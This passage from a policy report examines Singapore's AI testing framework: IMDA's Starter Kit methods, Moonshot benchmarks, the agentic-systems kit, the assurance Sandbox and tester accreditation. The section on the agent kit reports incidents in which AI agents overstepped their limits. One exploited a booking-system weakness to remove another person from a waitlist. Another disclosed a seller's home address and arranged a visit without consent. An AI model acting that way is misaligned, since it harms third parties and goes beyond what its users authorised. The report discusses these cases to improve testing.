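The developer compares the scores with the thresholds, but IMDA warns that an application that passes may still be unacceptable, for example if it is 99% accurate but the other 1% of its answers are dangerous. After reading the failures, the developer may tighten a threshold, or relax it if the failures are minor or another safeguard deals with them. IMDA wants developers to document any change and base it on evidence. This is sensible, but the kit is voluntary, so the organisation that wants to release the application also decides whether its reasons for the change are good enough.

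IMDA also recommends breaking the scores down, for example by medical field, demographic group or type of attack. Reading individual failures can reveal faults in the test itself, such as an LLM judge that marked good answers as bad, so IMDA advises running a small test before paying for a large one.

#### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

An LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time, so IMDA recommends repeating tests and looking at the average, best and worst scores. If that is too expensive, the developer can run the full set once and repeat a subset, such as the prompts that produced borderline answers. Repeating borderline prompts is a good way to find unstable behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much the overall score varies, because those prompts are not typical of the whole set.

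A confidence interval is a range that probably contains the true average. Suppose an application scores 94%, 95%, 96%, 97% and 98% in five runs of the same 100 prompts. The average is 96%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 98%. If the threshold is 95%, the average passes but part of the interval is below the threshold.

In the section on analysing results, IMDA explains that a narrower interval means less uncertainty. It gives no formula, minimum number of runs or rule for a case like this. A cautious developer could require the whole interval to be above the threshold. If scores vary a lot, IMDA suggests refining the system prompt or lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the LLM's answers are.

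An interval across runs leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Suppose another application passes the same 95 of 100 prompts every time. Its scores don't vary, so the interval across runs has no width. But if the prompts are a random sample of real requests, the application's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. To narrow that range, the developer would have to test more prompts rather than rerun the same ones.

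#### Retesting after release

IMDA considers a test before release to be only a snapshot, because the underlying model and the users can change. It recommends retesting on three occasions:

- **Scheduled reviews:** The developer repeats a small, targeted part of the original tests, more often where information goes out of date quickly, as with clinical guidance.
- **User feedback:** The developer adds tests for situations that the original set missed.
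- **Major changes:** After a new model, system prompt or feature, for example, the developer repeats the same benchmarks to see whether the application has become less safe.

### Pass marks, benchmarks and Moonshot

IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because the accuracy an application needs depends on its use. This is reasonable, but readers can learn little from a claim that an application "passed the Starter Kit tests" unless the developer also discloses the tests and thresholds.

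Shared benchmarks would make comparisons easier, but several that matter most in the region were unfinished in January 2026. IMDA was developing benchmarks on general facts about Singapore, Singapore's law and content that is undesirable in Singapore. It expected to add these to Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's testing software, by 2026. Two benchmarks for Southeast Asia, on facts and undesirable content, were to follow in stages from 2026. Developers can check the benchmarks' current status in Moonshot.

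In the meantime, IMDA suggested RabakBench and SGHateCheck, which test for harmful content in languages used in Singapore, including Singlish, the local form of English. It recommended no core benchmarks for bias or data leakage, because these risks depend too much on which decisions the application makes and which data it can access.

Moonshot lets a developer connect an application, choose a risk and a number of prompts, and run the test. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* says Moonshot then gives a grade from A to E and a file with every prompt, answer and evaluation. The guide tells users to judge for themselves what is acceptable, so an A does not certify that the application is safe.

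In February 2026, the software's documentation was also out of date. It still covered the four risks in the draft and listed version 3 of CyberSecEval, a benchmark for adversarial prompts, although IMDA's kit listed version 4 as available in Moonshot.

Most developers will need to write their own questions to test accuracy, as IMDA recommends for specialised applications. The AI Verify Foundation lists two ready-made accuracy tests: MMLU, which has 17,487 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to law, and a set of 276 true/false and multiple-choice questions about Singapore. Neither could show whether a shop's chatbot states the shop's refund policy correctly. IMDA also warns that testing a conversational chatbot only with multiple-choice questions would not produce meaningful results.

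### The kit for AI agents

The January kit is for applications that produce text. AI agents can also use tools, open files and change things in other systems. On 14 October 2026 IMDA launched the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), it has four steps:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Design the tests.
3. Analyse the test results and logs.
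4. Keep monitoring and retesting the agent.

*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA consulted government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Singtel. The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses and the decisions it makes along the way. Testers also check whether the agent stays within its permissions and whether the safeguards work.

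Checking only an agent's final output is not enough. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited an incident in which someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the user got a booking could have missed this. In another case, an agent from Meta gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. Arranging a collection may have been part of the agent's job, but it needed the seller's consent first.

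Component tests in the January kit already examine an application's internal steps, but mostly to find which part caused a bad answer. With an agent, an intermediate action can itself be harmful, even if every component works and the user is happy with the result. Testers therefore need logs of what the agent did as well as what it told the user. They also need a clear statement of what the agent was allowed to do, so that they can distinguish unauthorised actions from resourceful ones.

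## What the pilot and the kit have done for a market in AI testing

Companies often hire outside testers because they can't test an application themselves, so they may also be unable to judge the quality of a test or the competence of a testing firm. Josephine Teo said that deployers naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?", according to Md Nur in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*. Singapore's Economic Development Board (2026) reported the AI Verify Foundation's view that there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm and that technical testers are in short supply. If buyers can't judge quality, careful firms will struggle to charge more than careless ones.

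Participants in the pilot had raised the same problem a year earlier. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* gives the details of their four requests:

- **Shared practice:** They wanted training on risks and testing, and a way for testers and deployers to compare experiences, down to details such as the best metric for translation quality.
- **Standards:** They wanted common methods for every stage of a test, so that "same system, two testers = same outcome".
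- **Accreditation:** They wanted a scheme for firms that sell testing services and for testing software.
- **Automation:** They wanted stable test environments, and tools that smaller organisations could afford.

The four people the Foundation quoted in support of these requests all worked for testing firms, which stood to gain from most of them. But deployers also had reasons to want clearer rules. Standard Chartered and PwC spent considerable time on internal risk reviews and contracts before they could start testing, according to AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025). They wanted precedents on matters such as access and data, which a list of good testers would not have provided.

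### The Global AI Assurance Sandbox

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation opened the Sandbox, the pilot's successor, on 7 July 2025. They kept most of the pilot's entry rules but added that each application must contribute something new to their knowledge of testing. Examples of new topics at the time included AI agents, inappropriate data disclosure and industries that the pilot had not covered. This rule suits research but limits the Sandbox as a marketplace, because a company with an ordinary document chatbot might not qualify.

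The organisers introduce deployers to testers, and each deployer chooses one through commercial discussions. The pair has up to three months to finish the tests and write a case study. The case study covers the application's design, the risks, the test methods, the difficulties and the hours worked, but not the results. Regulators may observe unless a participant declines their involvement. No regulator approves the application at the end.

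IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation charge nothing for guidance or introductions. Testers may charge the deployer, and the Foundation warned that testers who had already done a free test in the pilot or the Sandbox were more likely to do so. In July 2025 the organisers were working towards paying part of the deployer's costs, on conditions that included testing in Singapore. They have not published how many deployers paid for testing, or how much.

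By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The total appears to include the pilot's 17, because GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) counts the 30 from February 2025. The remaining 13 match the number of case studies in the latest group. The pace therefore slowed from 17 applications in about four months to 13 in the next ten or so. This doesn't necessarily mean that interest fell, because the pilot had a fixed deadline and looser entry rules.

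The 13 newer applications are more varied than the pilot's. They include a legal research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law, a voicebot that medical students use to practise talking to patients, and a chatbot that gives children early emotional support. Vulcan tested a Thai company's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Knovel tested an accounting application that uses autonomous agents.

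### How a testing firm becomes accredited

Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on 18 May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation runs it and assesses each firm on five points, which AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out:

1. **Technical competence:** The Foundation checks the specific testing services that the firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the Starter Kit.
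2. **Good standing:** The firm needs a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
3. **Finances:** The firm must be financially sustainable.
4. **Operations:** The firm must have the staff and capacity to do the work.
5. **Business scope:** The firm's actual capabilities must match the business it says it does.

Firms pay no application or accreditation fee. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which they must apply for renewal and meet any updated requirements. The Foundation may introduce accredited firms to organisations looking for a tester. Only firms that sell testing as a service can apply, so the scheme meets only part of the pilot participants' request, which also covered software.

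Accreditation applies to a stated scope. IMDA's Ng Cher Pong said it does not mean that a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne. An employer that wants a hiring tool tested for bias therefore has to check that the firm's accreditation covers bias. The Foundation also lists several things that buyers should not assume:

- The assessment does not cover emergent risks, differences between deployments, or risks from integration with third-party systems.
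- It does not cover changes to an application after the test.
- It does not guarantee that the application is safe. The organisation that buys the test still decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

The exclusion of third-party systems leaves a large gap, because connections to other systems were one of the pilot's main reasons for testing whole applications. A buyer whose application depends on an outside payment or booking system would need to ask for extra tests. The 12-month period could also mislead people, because it applies to the testing firm, not the application, which may have a new model two months after an accredited firm tests it.

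### The first five firms

The AI Verify Foundation formally launched the scheme and named the first accredited firms on 14 October 2026. They were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five names appear among the pilot's testers, and four of the five tested applications in the latest Sandbox group:

| Accredited firm | Pilot applications (of 17) | Latest Sandbox group (of 13) |
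|---|---|---|
| AIDX Tech | 3 | 3 |
| Knovel Engineering | 1 | 3 |
| PwC Singapore | 2, under the name "PwC" | 0 |
| Resaro | 2 | 1 |
| Vulcan | 1 | 2 |

The five names account for 18 of the 30 applications, including one that AIDX shared with another tester.

The entry for PwC is uncertain because PwC is a network of separate national firms, and it is unclear which one did the testing. The AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot names only "PwC", and the Standard Chartered case study refers to PwC's global network. *Building trust in AI* (2025), an article by the British firm, describes the Standard Chartered test as PwC's work without naming a country. Leigh Bates, who contributed to the pilot report, works for the British firm. PwC Singapore may well have done the testing, but none of these sources confirms it.

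The list can be read as evidence that the pilot did what its organisers intended. It gave testers real applications to improve their methods on, and some of those testers then met published criteria. Without the pilot, Singapore might have had few firms with a relevant track record to accredit.

Early participants may have gained an advantage. They met potential customers through the pilot and built the kind of record that the scheme asks for. Lessons from the pilot also went into the Starter Kit, so these firms helped shape the guidelines that the Foundation now uses to assess them. A foreign newcomer would have to commit to doing business in Singapore before it could compete for the same introductions.

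Both readings are probably partly true. Taking part in the pilot did not guarantee early accreditation, since 11 of its 16 testing firms were not in the first batch. Some of them may not have wanted it. According to Md Nur, early interest had come from Advai, which was in the pilot, Ernst & Young, which was not, and Asenion, another Sandbox tester. They may still be applying. Ng encouraged more experienced firms to come forward, and later batches will show whether firms that were not in the pilot can be accredited.

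### Conflicts of interest

In a commercial test, the deployer usually chooses and pays the tester. A tester that wants more work has a reason to choose easy tests or to describe failures mildly. Dias's policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, distinguishes assurance firms under contract to a developer or deployer from independent organisations such as universities and civil society groups. The accredited firms belong to the first group. Independent organisations would have less reason to please the deployer, but they may lack the access and staff to test a bank's internal software.

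Some testers also sell other services. In the Standard Chartered case study, PwC says its work includes AI strategy, development and implementation. The pilot's independence rule did not prevent a testing firm from advising the same client on other matters.

Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion argued that accreditation lets testing firms prove their independence as well as their competence, but independence is not among the five published criteria. Accreditation could still help indirectly, because a firm that lost it after a careless test would also lose introductions and reputation. But someone would first have to discover the careless test, which is difficult when the results are confidential.

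The AI Verify Foundation has its own conflict of interest. One of the Sandbox's aims is to support "a viable AI assurance market", and the Foundation also decides which firms in that market to accredit. A scheme with very few accredited firms would look like a failure, so the Foundation has a reason not to be too strict. It charges no fees, so it lacks the usual financial motive for leniency. Publishing how many firms it rejects, and why, would help outsiders judge how strict it is.

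### Would two testers agree?

The pilot did not compare two testing firms' results on the same application and risks, and no published study appears to have done so. The Sandbox came close with Fourtitude, which entered a customer-service chatbot in each programme. AIDX tested the one in the pilot and Dynamo AI tested the one in the Sandbox, but the chatbot may have changed between the tests, and the results are private.

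The participants' goal of the "same outcome" also needs a more exact definition, because two equally good testers can disagree by chance. Suppose an application answers 95% of requests acceptably, and the threshold is also 95%. Two testers each try 100 random requests and score every answer correctly. Each tester has about a 62% chance of seeing at least 95 acceptable answers, so the chance that one passes the application and the other fails it is:

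2 × 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 47%

If the application were really 99% reliable, the two testers would disagree only about once in a thousand comparisons. A useful standard would therefore require two scores to agree only within their margins of error and not treat every split verdict as a sign of bad testing. Giving both testers the same prompts would remove this source of disagreement, but developers could then tune their applications to those prompts.

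Differences in judgement are harder to remove. Two firms may test for different risks, write prompts of different difficulty or instruct their LLM judges differently. Accreditors of ordinary laboratories often deal with such differences by sending the same sample to several laboratories and comparing the results. The AI Verify Foundation could similarly give each applicant the same AI application with known faults to test. Its published criteria don't mention such a comparison.

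Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a different remedy proposed by Resaro, a repeatable quality index that rates each of several qualities of an application on a five-level scale. A common scale would make reports easier to compare, but two testers could still rate the same application differently. Resaro would benefit if others adopted its index.

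### The British route

The United Kingdom has put more emphasis on building a profession. The government set out its plans in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). According to PwC, they include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, possible certification or registration later, and an £11 million fund for new tools and testing methods. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium for this work with BCS, a professional body for computing, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). In the roadmap, the government also considered having UKAS, the national accreditation body, accredit assurance firms. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* explains that UKAS would check impartiality and consistency as well as competence.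 For now, UKAS accredits organisations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. BSI (2025) became the first in November 2025. This route separates the accreditor from the certifier, but the certificate covers how a company manages AI, not whether a particular chatbot gives correct answers. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened a similar scheme a week after the pilot began, as announced in its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025).

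### How far the method has spread

One of the two main ways Singapore has promoted its testing method abroad is by proposing an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI in April 2026. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the proposal builds on the Starter Kit and the Sandbox, and aims to make results easier to reproduce and compare. If other countries agree to it, testers outside Singapore could use parts of the method without reading the kit. As of April, delegates from more than 35 national standards bodies were due to discuss the proposal.

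In July 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute adapted the kit for an international network of government-backed institutes that work on measuring and evaluating AI. The adaptation, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), keeps the kit's sequence of choosing risks, running tests and analysing failures. It gives more attention to the test environment, which should have the same tools, memory and filters as the real application but be isolated from live systems. It recommends checking whether an agent did what it reported doing. It also suggests measuring response time and cost, since an accurate application can still be too slow or expensive to use.

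The post shows that Singapore is offering its method to other countries, but it doesn't show that any have adopted it. The institute also considers how to make results comparable an open problem and calls for shared reporting standards. There is some evidence of outside interest. The British roadmap cites the pilot as an example of international work on testing norms, and foreign companies have taken part in both the pilot and the Sandbox.

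### Supply and demand

The evidence of supply is fairly strong. Singapore has five accredited firms, and the pilot and Sandbox have given other testers experience with real applications. CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, has also opened an accreditation for firms that test the security of generative AI, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. CREST and the AI Verify Foundation give much the same reason for accrediting testers, which is that buyers have had no independent way to check whether a tester understands the technology.

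The evidence of demand is weaker. Ng spoke of growing demand for independent assessments, but the reports of his speech give no figures. UKAS values the British AI assurance market at £1 billion without saying how much comes from testing applications. The 30 tests in Singapore show that some organisations will accept outside testing when a public body helps to arrange it, but not how many would find and pay a tester on their own.

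Testing is also voluntary, and Dias names a lack of incentives as a general problem for AI assurance. Teo (2026), in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, argued that companies should see assurance as a "strategic competitive advantage", because customers will prefer a company that can show its product is safe. She compared it to the measures that give people confidence in aviation and healthcare, but the law requires many of those. Her argument also works only if customers can tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Accreditation may help, though buyers would still need to know what the testing firm checked and found.

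Better evidence would include the number of tests that deployers paid for in full, contracts that require a test by an accredited firm, or insurers that charge less after such a test. The announcements of AI TAP mention none of these. The most encouraging sign so far is that three of the pilot's deployers, Changi General Hospital, NCS and Fourtitude, returned to the Sandbox for another test. Each worked with a different tester the second time, so they were not continuing an existing contract. Whether they paid the full price is not public.
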